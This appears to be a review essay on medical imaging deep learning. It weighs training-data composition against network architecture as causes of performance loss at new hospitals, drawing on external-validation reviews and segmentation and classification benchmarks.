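# Dataset design and model architecture as limits on generalisation in medical deep learning

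## What is being compared, and how large is the loss at a new hospital?

Medical deep learning uses neural networks to read medical data, most often images such as X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and photographs of the retina. A neural network is a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the network's output mostly matches the diagnoses already attached to a set of images. Developers then test the network on images not used in training. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022) counted 14 clinical radiology papers of this sort from 2015 and 237 from 2019 in their systematic review, *Radiology artificial intelligence* (RAISE).

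Many medical deep learning models work well on patients from the hospital that supplied the training images but less well on patients from elsewhere. Developers can try to reduce this loss by collecting different data or designing a different network, both of which take time and money. Which of the two matters more is an empirical question, but the answer depends heavily on what one compares.

### An example from chest X-rays

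Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network with fifty layers, to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. From TBX11K, a public collection, they took 600 X-rays of people with tuberculosis, 3,000 of healthy people and 3,000 of people with some other illness. They trained the network on 80 per cent of these images and used the other 20 per cent to choose which version to keep. They did this five times, each with a different random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training such as the order of the images. They then tested all five models on three sets of new images.

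| Test images | Contents | Mean AUC over five seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBX11K, held out | 200 tuberculosis, 800 healthy, 800 otherwise ill | 0.997 | 0.001 |
| Shenzhen, China | 336 tuberculosis, 326 normal | 0.630 | 0.075 |
| Montgomery County, United States | 58 tuberculosis, 80 normal | 0.615 | 0.035 |

An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so the model went from nearly perfect to only somewhat better than guessing. The tuberculosis may have been less visible at the two outside sites, or the X-rays may have looked different for technical reasons. Harder comparison patients can't explain the fall, because the Shenzhen and Montgomery sets contain only normal X-rays beside the tuberculosis cases, while the held-out TBX11K images include 800 people with other illnesses, who are harder to tell apart from tuberculosis patients.

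The held-out TBX11K images are an internal test because they are new cases from the same source as the training data. Shenzhen and Montgomery are external tests because neither supplied any training images. The generalisation gap is a trained model's internal performance minus its external performance, which here is 0.367 for Shenzhen and 0.382 for Montgomery. Most papers call these tests "internal validation" and "external validation", but "test" is clearer because "validation" in machine learning also means the tuning step, for which Akhtar and colleagues set aside 20 per cent of their training images. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) found in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* that papers on diagnostic imaging use the word inconsistently.

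The tuberculosis model depended on its architecture, training configuration, dataset composition and labels. The architecture is the structure of the network. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, whereas a transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to all the others. The training configuration is everything else that goes into training apart from the data. Akhtar and colleagues shrank the images to 224 by 224 pixels, rotated them at random by up to five degrees, used a learning rate of 0.0001 and stopped after at most 20 passes through the data. Dataset composition means which patients, diseases, scanners and hospitals the data contain, and in what proportions (tuberculosis made up 9.1 per cent of the training images). The labels are the diagnoses that the network learns to reproduce. Here they came from each dataset's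 own annotators, with no common laboratory standard across sites.

Pretraining is hard to place among these because it adds data without changing the medical dataset. The network started with weights learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

### What AUC and the Dice score measure

Across all possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, the AUC is the share in which the model gives the diseased patient the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three patients with tuberculosis score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Only one of the nine pairs is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

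Adding a thousand more healthy patients with the same mix of scores would not change the AUC, so it does not depend on how common the disease is, but it does depend on who the patients without the disease are. Akhtar and colleagues also tested MedSigLIP, a medical model from Google that matches images to written descriptions, on 200 tuberculosis X-rays. Its AUC was 0.953 when these were compared with X-rays from 800 healthy people, and 0.647 when the same 200 were compared with X-rays from 800 people with other illnesses.

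A clinic usually needs a yes or a no, so it chooses a threshold and flags every patient who scores above it. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. With a threshold of 0.5, sensitivity and specificity are both 2/3 for the six patients above. If a different scanner halves every score, the order of the patients stays the same and the AUC is still 0.89, but no patient scores above 0.5 and sensitivity drops to zero. Similar shifts happen in practice. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a chest X-ray model whose specificity at one fixed threshold ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets.

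The usual measure for models that outline structures such as tumours is the Dice score, which is twice the area that the predicted and reference outlines share, divided by the sum of their two areas. If the model marks 80 pixels, the radiologist marked 100, and 72 pixels are in both, the score is 144/180, or 80 per cent. The same error lowers the score more for small structures. If a model misses 8 pixels and gets the rest right, it scores 96 per cent on a 100-pixel tumour but 67 per cent on a 16-pixel one. A model will therefore score lower at a hospital that sees smaller tumours, even if its errors there are the same size.

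### How hospitals differ

*Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* is one of many papers to list the reasons why sites differ. In full, *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) mentions scanners, protocols, compression and preprocessing, then the mix of patients, then labelling practices. These correspond roughly to three kinds of shift that statisticians distinguish. Write x for an image and y for its label:

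- A shift in the images changes p(x), the probability of meeting a given image, while the right label for any given image stays the same. A new scanner with higher contrast is the standard case.
- A shift in disease frequency changes p(y), the share of patients with each label, while tuberculosis patients go on looking like tuberculosis patients.
- Concept shift changes p(y|x), the label given the image, because the sites mean different things by the label. One hospital may record a faint shadow as pneumonia and another may wait for a laboratory result.

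The categories overlap a little, because a change in disease frequency alters the chance that a suspicious image means disease, and in that sense also alters p(y|x). If a test has 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, 90 per cent of the people it flags have the disease when half the patients are ill, but only 50 per cent do when one patient in ten is ill. The term "concept shift" refers only to cases where the same image from the same patient would get a different label.

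Different kinds of shift need different remedies. Training images from more scanners may help with a shift in the images, and a new threshold may deal with a change in disease frequency. Concept shift is harder to correct because the hospitals label the same images differently. If two hospitals would disagree on one image in ten, a model that agrees perfectly with the first can agree with the second on only 90 per cent of images, regardless of its architecture or how many images from the first hospital it was trained on.

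In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of changing scanners. They took seven public datasets of CT, MRI and X-ray images and divided each into two groups by scanner manufacturer. They trained a network on each group, tested it on held-out patients from both groups, and repeated this with ten seeds. In 11 of the 14 comparisons, the AUC was lower on the other group's images. The average change in AUC was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT. They suggest that the drop is smallest for CT because manufacturers have standardised it most, whereas MRI operators choose timing settings that directly change the contrast between tissues.

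The MRI average depends heavily on one result. A network trained to find prostate tumours on Siemens scans scored 0.791 on other Siemens scans and 0.505, which is chance, on scans from other makers. Without that case, the average MRI loss is 0.034. Part of the drop may have little to do with the scanner, because a network trained on the other makers' scans scored only 0.692 on the same test patients. Those patients were probably harder to classify, or the training data from the other makers were poorer. Compared with this second network, the Siemens network lost 0.187 rather than 0.286.

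Conversely, a model can keep its score on a new scanner and still do worse than a locally trained model. A breast MRI network trained on Siemens scans scored 0.791 on Siemens scans and 0.796 on General Electric (GE) scans, but a network trained on GE scans scored 0.836 on the GE scans. The breast results varied by around 0.1 between seeds, so this difference may be chance. Comparing the outside model with a locally trained one on the same patients seems a better way to measure the loss from changing scanners, but few studies have the data to do it.

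Patient mix can produce a gap in the same way. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) treated several hospitals in turn as the external site and scored predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Performance was worse at four hospitals than in the internal test. When the analysis kept only the external patients who resembled those in the development data, the gap shrank or vanished at three of the four. A generalisation gap therefore depends partly on which patients a hospital treats, though predictions really are worse for patients who resemble nobody in the training data.

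### Comparing an architecture with a dataset

Let P(a, d, s) be the performance, on one fixed external test, of a model with architecture a, training data d and random seed s, with the same training configuration throughout. Let M(a, d) be the average of P(a, d, s) over the seeds. Then:

- The architecture spread for training data d is the highest M(a, d) minus the lowest, over all the architectures tried.
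- The data effect for architecture a is the highest M(a, d) minus the lowest, over all the training sets tried.
- The seed noise is the standard deviation of P(a, d, s) over s, with architecture and data both fixed.

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) also defines the architecture spread as best minus worst under one fixed protocol. P has to come from an external test because models with similar internal scores can perform very differently on outside data. In *Elbow trauma in children*, two models for detecting injuries on X-rays had internal AUCs of 0.983 and 0.975. In an external test on 120 patients, their AUCs were 0.916 and 0.793.

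The following numbers are invented. They show external AUCs for two architectures, each trained on two datasets of equal size.

| Architecture | Training data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 10,000 images, one hospital | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Transformer | 10,000 images, one hospital | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Convolutional | 10,000 images, five hospitals | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
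| Transformer | 10,000 images, five hospitals | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

In this imaginary experiment, the data matter more than the architecture. The architecture spread is 0.02 with data from one hospital and 0.01 with data from five, while the data effect is 0.07 for the convolutional network and 0.06 for the transformer. The seed noise is 0.02 in the first two rows and 0.01 in the others. With noise of 0.02 and three seeds each, two equally good architectures would differ by 0.02 or more about one time in five, so the transformer's lead in the first two rows could easily be luck. A difference of 0.07 would almost never arise by chance.

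Best-minus-worst differences grow with the number of candidates. If someone ran eight equally good architectures once each, with seed noise of 0.02, the best would beat the worst by about 0.06 on average. A comparison of eight architectures with two datasets is therefore biased towards finding a larger effect for architecture, unless each architecture is run with several seeds.

*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) uses a rule, fixed in advance, to account for seed noise. A gain in internal accuracy counts only if it exceeds the noise, which was 0.0045, and appears with all three seeds. Neither of the paper's two new ways of combining networks met both conditions. Seed noise can be far larger on an external test. For the tuberculosis model, it was 0.001 internally and 0.075 at Shenzhen, so internal noise cannot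 be used to judge external differences.

In the same study, changing the data had an effect that is hard to tell from noise. Akhtar and colleagues removed images that looked like possible duplicates across their datasets, including 166 of the 6,600 training images, and retrained the same architecture. On the remaining Shenzhen images, the AUC of the five models' averaged predictions rose from 0.633 to 0.733. But when the models were compared seed by seed, the mean gain was 0.075 with a standard deviation of 0.130, and two of the five got worse.

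Even with good statistics, whether data or architecture is "dominant" depends on which alternatives the researchers tried. If the invented table also included a small, outdated network that scored 0.70 on the data from one hospital, the architecture spread there would rise from 0.02 to 0.12, well above the data effect. In a real example, Vangala and colleagues compared nine networks on children's chest X-rays, eight of them pretrained. In their results table, the pretrained networks score from 0.893 to 0.974, a spread of 0.081. (Their text gives 0.026, which does not match the table.) The ninth, a small network without pretraining, scored 0.748. Including it raises the spread to 0.226, though some of the increase surely reflects the missing pretraining rather than the architecture. The test images came with the training dataset, so these scores don't measure external performance, but a low-scoring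 network would widen the spread in external results in the same way. The choice of training sets can inflate the data effect just as easily, since a set of adults and a set of children will differ far more than two random halves of one hospital's archive.

Trying another published architecture may take a few days of computing, whereas adding a hospital takes contracts, ethical approval and many hours of expert labelling. Changing the architecture can therefore be the better use of a team's effort even when the gain is small, and occasionally the gain is larger. *A Multi-Center Dataset and Benchmark for SYNTAX Segmentation of Coronary Angiograms* (2026) compared networks that outline the heart's arteries. With half the training data, one network matched the accuracy that most of the others reached with all of it. Switching to it from one of those others improved accuracy about as much as doubling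 the dataset. Every network's accuracy was still rising as the researchers added data, so switching networks and adding data could both still help.

In that benchmark, the researchers left one medical centre out of training at a time and tested on it. The centres differ in size, so each run changed both the variety and the number of training images, and the researchers say they cannot separate the two effects. The invented table avoids this problem by keeping the total number of training images at 10,000.

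### How much performance falls

The RAISE review covers 535 radiology papers from 2015 to 2019. Of these, 109 tested a model on data from an outside institution, and 77 gave figures that allow a direct comparison with the internal test. Performance fell by 6 per cent on average. The results ranged from a gain of 4 per cent to a loss of 44 per cent, and 60 of the 77 studies (78 per cent) lost 10 per cent or less. The median AUC in the review was about 0.90, and a 6 per cent fall would lower it to about 0.85. At that level, a model puts about 15 per cent of patient pairs in the wrong order, up from 10 per cent.

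*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 86 algorithms from papers published between January 2015 and April 2021. External performance was lower for 70 (81 per cent). The loss was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 (49 per cent), and at least 0.10 for 21 (24 per cent). In both this review and RAISE, roughly three quarters of models lost less than 0.10 or 10 per cent. The periods overlap, though, so the two reviews probably share many studies and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

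Yu and colleagues also looked for features of the studies that went with a larger or smaller gap, and found none. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes them as finding no statistically significant effect of the size of the development dataset or the number of institutions behind it. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that models trained on bigger and more varied data generalise better, because the 86 algorithms dealt with different organs, diseases and scanners, the external sets were often small, and Yu and colleagues could not pool the results statistically. A real effect of the data could easily be hidden in such a mixed group. RAISE has a similarly loose comparison of architectures, in which studies that used the U-Net, a popular network for drawing outlines, had an average Dice score of 0.877, and studies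 with custom networks 0.895. The studies had different tasks, so these similar scores are weak evidence of how the networks compare.

More recent reviews are smaller. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for CT and MRI studies from 2022 to mid-2025 and included six. They report a median AUC loss of about 0.03. The review's table gives AUCs for both tests for only four of the six, and omits them for the model with the worst result, a neck fracture detector. *SpineMAE*, a later paper on the same task, lists a fall in that detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.85. Including it would raise the median loss to 0.04. The detector's sensitivity hardly changed at the new hospital (85 to 86 per cent), but its specificity fell from 94 to 70 per cent. False alarms therefore rose from 6 to 30 in every hundred patients without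 a fracture, an increase a hospital would notice long before a change in AUC.

Single-disease reviews from 2026 report widely varying results. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4 to 98.2 per cent at an outside hospital, and a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review on a cancer of the eye, all three models that were tested externally did about as well or better on the external data, with one rising from 0.864 to 0.931. The review suggests that a difference between the patient groups may explain that rise.

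*Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a meta-analysis on age-related macular degeneration, another eye disease, reports an average sensitivity of 0.91 for studies with an external test and 0.90 for studies without one. These two figures come from different models, so their similarity does not show that the generalisation gap is zero.

All these numbers come from the minority of researchers who tested their models externally and published the results. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, 18.8 per cent of studies had an external test. Those studies had a slightly higher average Dice score than the rest (0.905 against 0.887, a difference that chance could explain), and the review suggests that groups with stronger methods may be more willing to test them externally. The RAISE reviewers point to possible publication bias, because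 so many of the published models hold up well that some failures have probably gone unpublished. Both effects would make the published average loss smaller than the true one.

Easy external sets can also make the loss look smaller than it is. Yu and colleagues found that several algorithms in their review performed better on external data than on internal data, but they warn against taking this as proof that the algorithms generalise. An external set may contain only clear-cut examples, which seems to have happened in the study with the largest gain, where the external images came from a public breast ultrasound collection. The images may also contain a shortcut, a cue with no medical connection to the disease, such as text burned into the picture that gives away the diagnosis. Harder cases at the new site instead enlarge the gap, as the matched-patient analysis found at three hospitals.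 On balance, the typical loss is probably somewhat larger than the reviews' averages, though a few of the largest losses may be due as much to the patients as to the model.

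## How much does the choice of architecture matter?

Most published comparisons of architectures are between convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba models, which differ mainly in how they combine information from distant parts of an image. Many of these comparisons concern segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or a tumour, because researchers have proposed so many new networks for it.

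### How the networks process an image

A layer of a convolutional network computes each output value from a small neighbourhood of its input, typically a cube of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) for a CT or MRI scan. It multiplies the 27 values by 27 learned weights and adds the results, using the same weights at every position. The network therefore doesn't have to learn separately what a tumour looks like in each place, which helps when there are few scans to learn from. A single layer responds only to local patterns such as edges, so the network needs many layers before distant regions can affect the same output. The U-Net, a convolutional design from 2015, shrinks the image in steps, enlarges it again to full size, and copies detail from the early layers to the late ones to keep the outlines sharp.

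A transformer turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers called a token. From each token it computes a query, a key and a value, and it combines them with the formula

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where d is the length of a query. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of that other token's value goes into the result. Any two parts of the scan can affect each other within one layer, so researchers expected transformers to pick up large-scale patterns that convolutional networks miss. The drawback is cost, which grows with the square of the number of tokens. A cube of 128 voxels a side gives 512 tokens with patches of 16 voxels a side, and so about 262,000 pairs. With patches of 8 voxels it gives 4,096 tokens and nearly 17 million pairs. SwinUNETR, a widely used medical transformer, saves computation by comparing tokens only within small windows,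 which it shifts between layers so that information can spread.

Mamba models go through the tokens in sequence and update a running summary h. In simplified form, hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ, where xₜ is the current token and yₜ the output. The matrices depend on the token, so the model can learn which information to carry forward and which to drop. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, and researchers hoped Mamba could relate distant tokens as a transformer does, with less computation. An image has no natural reading order, so SegMamba, a Mamba model for 3D scans, goes through the tokens forwards, backwards and across slices, and adds up the results.

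### Nineteen methods on six datasets

In 2018 a group at the German Cancer Research Center released nnU-Net, a fairly ordinary U-Net with software that configures training based on the dataset's properties. The software decides, for instance, how finely to resample the scans and how large a block of each scan to train on. Papers on new architectures kept reporting better results than U-Nets, so in *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024), Isensee, Wald and colleagues retested many of these architectures. Isensee also led the work on nnU-Net, so the group had a stake in the outcome.

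They compared 19 methods, 16 of them inside the nnU-Net framework and three inside Auto3DSeg, a rival framework that also configures itself. They split the scans in each of six public datasets into five parts, trained five times with a different part left out each time, and averaged the scores on the left-out parts (five-fold cross-validation). Every run had to fit on one graphics card with 40 GB of memory. This limit did not equalise computation, since training took from 8 to 233 hours. All but one method started from random weights. They used a method's own configuration procedure if it had one, and otherwise its published settings for the most similar dataset or its defaults. If training failed to converge, they lowered the learning rate.

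The table gives Dice scores in per cent for eight of the methods, all run in the nnU-Net framework. The number of scans is under each dataset's name. ResEnc XL is a larger nnU-Net with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. MedNeXt is a convolutional network with some design features borrowed from transformers.

| Method | Family | BTCV, abdominal organs (30) | ACDC, heart (200) | LiTS, liver tumours (131) | BraTS, brain tumours (1,251) | KiTS, kidney tumours (489) | AMOS, abdominal organs (360) |
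|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | Convolutional | 83.08 | 91.54 | 80.09 | 91.24 | 86.04 | 88.64 |
| nnU-Net ResEnc XL | Convolutional | 83.28 | 91.48 | 81.19 | 91.18 | 88.67 | 89.68 |
| MedNeXt L k5 | Convolutional | 85.04 | 92.62 | 82.34 | 91.50 | 87.74 | 89.73 |
| SwinUNETR | Transformer | 78.89 | 91.29 | 76.50 | 90.68 | 81.27 | 83.81 |
| nnFormer | Transformer | 80.86 | 92.40 | 77.40 | 90.22 | 75.85 | 81.55 |
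| CoTr | Convolutional and transformer | 81.95 | 90.56 | 79.10 | 90.73 | 84.59 | 88.02 |
| U-Mamba Bot | Mamba | 83.51 | 91.79 | 80.40 | 91.26 | 86.22 | 89.13 |
| U-Mamba without its Mamba layers | Convolutional | 83.69 | 91.89 | 80.57 | 91.26 | 85.98 | 89.04 |

Across the 16 methods in the nnU-Net framework, the architecture spread is 12.8 points on KiTS but only 1.3 on BraTS. Most of the KiTS spread comes from the transformers; among the convolutional networks alone, it is 3.7 points. Architecture can matter on an internal test, but in this benchmark it mattered mostly because some newer designs did worse than the original nnU-Net. Isensee and colleagues write that the transformers fail to match even the original nnU-Net, which is true on five of the datasets. On ACDC, however, nnFormer scored 92.40 and a second version of SwinUNETR scored 92.01, both above the original nnU-Net's 91.54.

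The last two rows come from an experiment that the original U-Mamba paper did not include. U-Mamba adds Mamba layers to a U-Net with residual connections. When Isensee and colleagues switched off the Mamba layers and kept everything else, the score on KiTS fell from 86.22 to 85.98, a small drop compared with the variation of two to three points between folds. The average score over the six datasets was 87.05 with the layers and 87.07 without them. The gain in the original paper apparently came from the residual U-Net.

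### Architecture or training configuration?

SwinUNETR scored 81.27 on KiTS in the nnU-Net framework and 52.82 in Auto3DSeg, a difference of 28 points for the same architecture on the same data. Within one framework, SwinUNETR and the original nnU-Net were less than 5 points apart. The comparison between frameworks is imperfect because Auto3DSeg loads pretrained weights for SwinUNETR, while the nnU-Net version started from scratch. The gap was also largest on KiTS, and on AMOS SwinUNETR did slightly better in Auto3DSeg (85.05 against 83.81).

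A smaller experiment with SegResNet, a convolutional network, better isolates the effect of the training configuration. On one fold of KiTS, SegResNet scored 83.73 with Auto3DSeg's defaults. Training on eight GPUs with a batch eight times as large lowered the score to 76.81. Longer training and finer resampling then raised it to 85.60, and even longer training on larger image patches raised it to 87.77. The scores span 11 points, with the architecture and data fixed. The best run took 247 GPU hours, while the original nnU-Net scored 86.25 on the same fold in 9 GPU hours.

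An apparent architectural advantage can also come partly from configuration. MedNeXt resamples every scan to one-millimetre cubes, whereas nnU-Net often keeps the slices thicker. When Isensee and colleagues gave a residual nnU-Net the same one-millimetre cubes, its score on ACDC rose from 91.69 to 92.64, almost matching MedNeXt's 92.65. On BTCV, the change closed about half of the gap between the two models.

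The same reasoning can be applied to the benchmark. Isensee and colleagues developed nnU-Net's automatic settings for U-Nets, and they lowered a transformer's learning rate only until training converged, rather than searching for the best value. Transformers might have done better with a configuration designed for them. The researchers reply that SegResNet was also the best of the three methods in Auto3DSeg, so the lead of convolutional networks isn't just a product of nnU-Net. This is some evidence, but it comes from only three methods, and Auto3DSeg's other convolutional network, DiNTS, did badly.

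### Which datasets can separate the methods?

A benchmark is of little use if chance differences between test cases are larger than the differences between methods. Isensee and colleagues therefore calculated a suitability ratio for each dataset. They divided the standard deviation of the methods' average scores by the average standard deviation of a single method's scores across the five folds. A ratio below 1 means that scores vary more between folds than between methods. On KiTS the two standard deviations are 9.03 and 2.07 points, so the ratio is about 4.4.

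| Dataset | Ratio, all 19 methods | Ratio without the three Auto3DSeg methods |
|---|---|---|
| AMOS | 4.74 | 4.77 |
| KiTS | 4.35 | 1.63 |
| ACDC | 3.57 | 1.02 |
| LiTS | 1.32 | 0.63 |
| BraTS | 1.27 | 0.53 |
| BTCV | 0.94 | 0.65 |

Isensee and colleagues recommend AMOS, KiTS and ACDC based on the ratios in the first column. The second column excludes the Auto3DSeg methods, two of which did very badly on ACDC. Without them, the ratio for ACDC drops to about 1, and only AMOS stays where it was. The ratio therefore depends on which methods are compared, as the architecture spread does.

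The ratio also probably overstates the noise. All the methods used the same folds, and a fold with unusually hard cases lowers every score. If two networks both vary by 3 points between folds but one is always 1 point ahead, the lead is consistent even though the ratio looks poor. The standard deviation of the fold-by-fold difference between two networks would be a better measure of noise when comparing them. Many papers that claim a superior architecture rely heavily on BTCV or BraTS. The low ratios on these datasets are a reason to distrust small leads there, but they don't prove that the networks are equally good.

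### Newer segmentation results

In *From Claims to Evidence*, Mohammadi Kazaj, Baj and colleagues (2025) compared 15 networks, a collection they call nnUZoo. They used nnU-Net's preprocessing throughout and trained each network for 250 rounds with the same batch and block sizes. The networks performed similarly on microscope images, heart ultrasound and heart MRI. On the three datasets with many organs to outline, two transformers had much lower Dice scores than the other networks.

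| Network | Abdominal CT | Abdominal MRI | PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 78 | 74 | 73 |
| UNETR (transformer) | 47 | 56 | 50 |
| Swin Transformer | 60 | 61 | 50 |
| SegMamba | 75 | 70 | 72 |
| SS2D²Net (Mamba and convolutional) | 80 | 74 | 72 |

UNETR had the highest score on the microscope images, 72 against 69 for nnU-Net, but the test set had only 101 images, which varied a great deal, so the difference could easily be chance. SS2D²Net, one of the group's own designs, about equalled nnU-Net, and the group's Mamba-based networks took roughly 5 to 20 times as long to train. Mohammadi Kazaj and colleagues used a single split of the training data, and they acknowledge that only nnU-Net adapted itself to each dataset. UNETR had 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on every dataset, while nnU-Net had between 29 and 62 million. Unsuitable settings may therefore explain part of the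 31-point loss on abdominal CT, though they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

*Primus* (Wald, Roy and colleagues, 2025), from the same Heidelberg group as nnU-Net Revisited, gives the most useful explanation of why medical transformers did badly. The researchers studied nine popular medical transformers and counted how many of their parameters were in transformer blocks. In SwinUNETR only 7.9 per cent were, and the network has nearly twice as many parameters outside those blocks as a whole nnU-Net has. They then replaced the transformer blocks with a step that passes its input on unchanged. Six of the nine networks lost less than 3 per cent of their performance, and some improved. The networks that did depend on their transformer blocks, such as UNETR and nnFormer, were among the weakest. The "transformers" in earlier benchmarks were therefore often convolutional networks with a few transformer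 layers added.

Wald and colleagues next built a network that does most of its processing in transformer blocks, and tested each change on one fold of four datasets. A plain transformer with patches 16 voxels wide averaged 77.0. Reducing the patch width to 8 voxels raised this to 79.4. Adding rotary position embeddings, which feed the relative positions of the tokens into the attention formula, raised it to 87.3. Two of the four runs without these embeddings had been unstable, so some of that gain reflects more reliable training. The final design, PrimusV2, which first passes the image through a few convolutional layers, reached 88.9. Removing its transformer blocks lowered this to 84.0.

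On nine datasets, including the four used during development, a medium-sized PrimusV2 averaged 81.4. The original nnU-Net averaged 80.7, a residual nnU-Net 81.5, MedNeXt 81.7, SwinUNETR 76.2 and UNETR 70.7. This changes the 2024 ranking, because a network centred on transformer blocks can now match the best convolutional ones. The top scores are still very close, with four networks within one point of each other. However, the results also show that details of an architecture can make a difference of ten points or more, at least when the starting point is poor.

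Two benchmarks from 2026 seem to disagree about how architecture families rank. *Benchmarking CNN-based Models against Transformer-based Models for Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation* (2026) found that SegResNet beat UNETR, SwinUNETR and UNETR++ on abdominal CT under identical conditions. *A Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Models* (Torrejón, Hernández and Sánchez, 2026) compared five networks on two sets of brain tumour scans, and two Mamba models ranked highest on both. One of them, SegMambaV2, scored 72.5 on meningiomas and 75.6 on treated gliomas, while a 3D U-Net scored 67.4 and 71.4.

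The baseline in that comparison, a 3D U-Net, was weak. It had 2 million parameters, while SegMambaV2 had 139 million. Torrejón and colleagues trained every network for at most 100 passes through the data, used a learning rate ten times lower for the Mamba models, and did not train nnU-Net. When Wald and colleagues trained the earlier SegMamba inside the nnU-Net framework for much longer, it averaged 79.1 over their nine datasets, below the original nnU-Net's 80.7. SegMamba probably beats a small U-Net when training is short, but not a well-configured U-Net of ordinary size.

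The meningioma ranking also depends heavily on one small region. SwinUNETR came last with 66.1 because it scored 29.5 on the part of the tumour core that does not take up contrast dye. That part makes up 2.5 per cent of the total tumour volume, and two thirds of the patients do not have it. If the scores were averaged over the other two regions, SwinUNETR would have come second of the five.

### Classifying images

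For classification, where the network names a disease instead of outlining it, the differences are generally smaller. In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) trained 16 convolutional networks on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, and averaged each network's AUC over five findings and the category "no finding". Networks pretrained on everyday photographs scored between 0.853 and 0.866. Two versions of EfficientNet had the highest and lowest scores, with the larger version scoring lowest, so the differences look more like noise than a ranking of designs.

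Without pretraining, AUC ranged from 0.814 for MobileNetV2 to 0.866 for InceptionV3, a spread of 0.052 that is unlikely to be due to chance. Pretraining raised MobileNetV2's AUC to 0.854. Ke and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a network's accuracy on the photographs and its AUC on the X-rays (a rank correlation of 0.06 with pretraining and 0.08 without). High accuracy on everyday images is therefore little reason to choose a network for chest X-rays.

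A newer comparison on chest X-rays, *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification* (2026), had a similar result with more recent networks. Every network, including older convolutional ones and a transformer, had a test accuracy above 90 per cent. The best, a modern convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny, had an accuracy of 96.3 per cent on the validation images and 92.3 per cent on the test images. This drop of 4 percentage points was larger than the difference in test accuracy between the best and worst networks.

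In *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection*, Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2025) covered more kinds of image. They trained ten models on 12 datasets, from chest X-rays to blood cells, at four resolutions and with three random seeds. When they trained all the weights on images of 224 by 224 pixels, average accuracy ranged from 82.4 per cent for EfficientNet-B4 to 87.1 per cent for DenseNet-121. Both are convolutional, and a standard transformer reached 86.1 per cent, so knowing whether a model was convolutional or a transformer would not have helped much in choosing one.

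The training configuration affected accuracy at least as much as the architecture did. Increasing image resolution from 28 to 128 pixels a side added between 4.3 and 9.3 points of accuracy, depending on the model, while the spread between models at 128 pixels was 4.8 points. The ranking of models also changed with the training method. When Doerrich and colleagues froze the pretrained weights and trained only a final layer, a transformer pretrained with DINO led with 85.1 per cent, ahead of DenseNet-121 with 82.2. A team might reasonably choose DenseNet-121 if it has the resources to retrain a whole network, and the transformer otherwise.

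### Do transformers need more data?

Defenders of transformers can also argue that these comparisons are unfair because medical segmentation datasets often contain only a few hundred scans. A transformer must learn from examples which parts of an image belong together, whereas a convolutional network has locality built in. Isensee and colleagues accept this point and limit their conclusion to networks trained from scratch on datasets of modest size.

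Wald and colleagues tested this for their nine older transformers. They trained each one on between 1 and 100 per cent of 1,000 CT scans, with and without its transformer blocks, and tested it on 251 other scans. If a lack of data had limited the transformer blocks, their contribution should have grown as scans were added. It grew in four networks, including UNETR and SwinUNETR, but did not clearly grow in the other five. Only CoTr outperformed the U-Net, and only at the larger dataset sizes. Wald and colleagues conclude that dataset size was not the main obstacle, and the success of PrimusV2 without extra data supports this. But a thousand scans is far fewer than the millions of images used to train transformers elsewhere, so the experiment cannot rule out an advantage at that scale.

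The frozen-weight results suggest that pretraining may help transformers more than it helps convolutional networks, but both can gain from it. Pretraining STU-Net, a convolutional network, on a large CT collection raised its score on KiTS from 85.84 to 88.32.

### Do the rankings hold at a new hospital?

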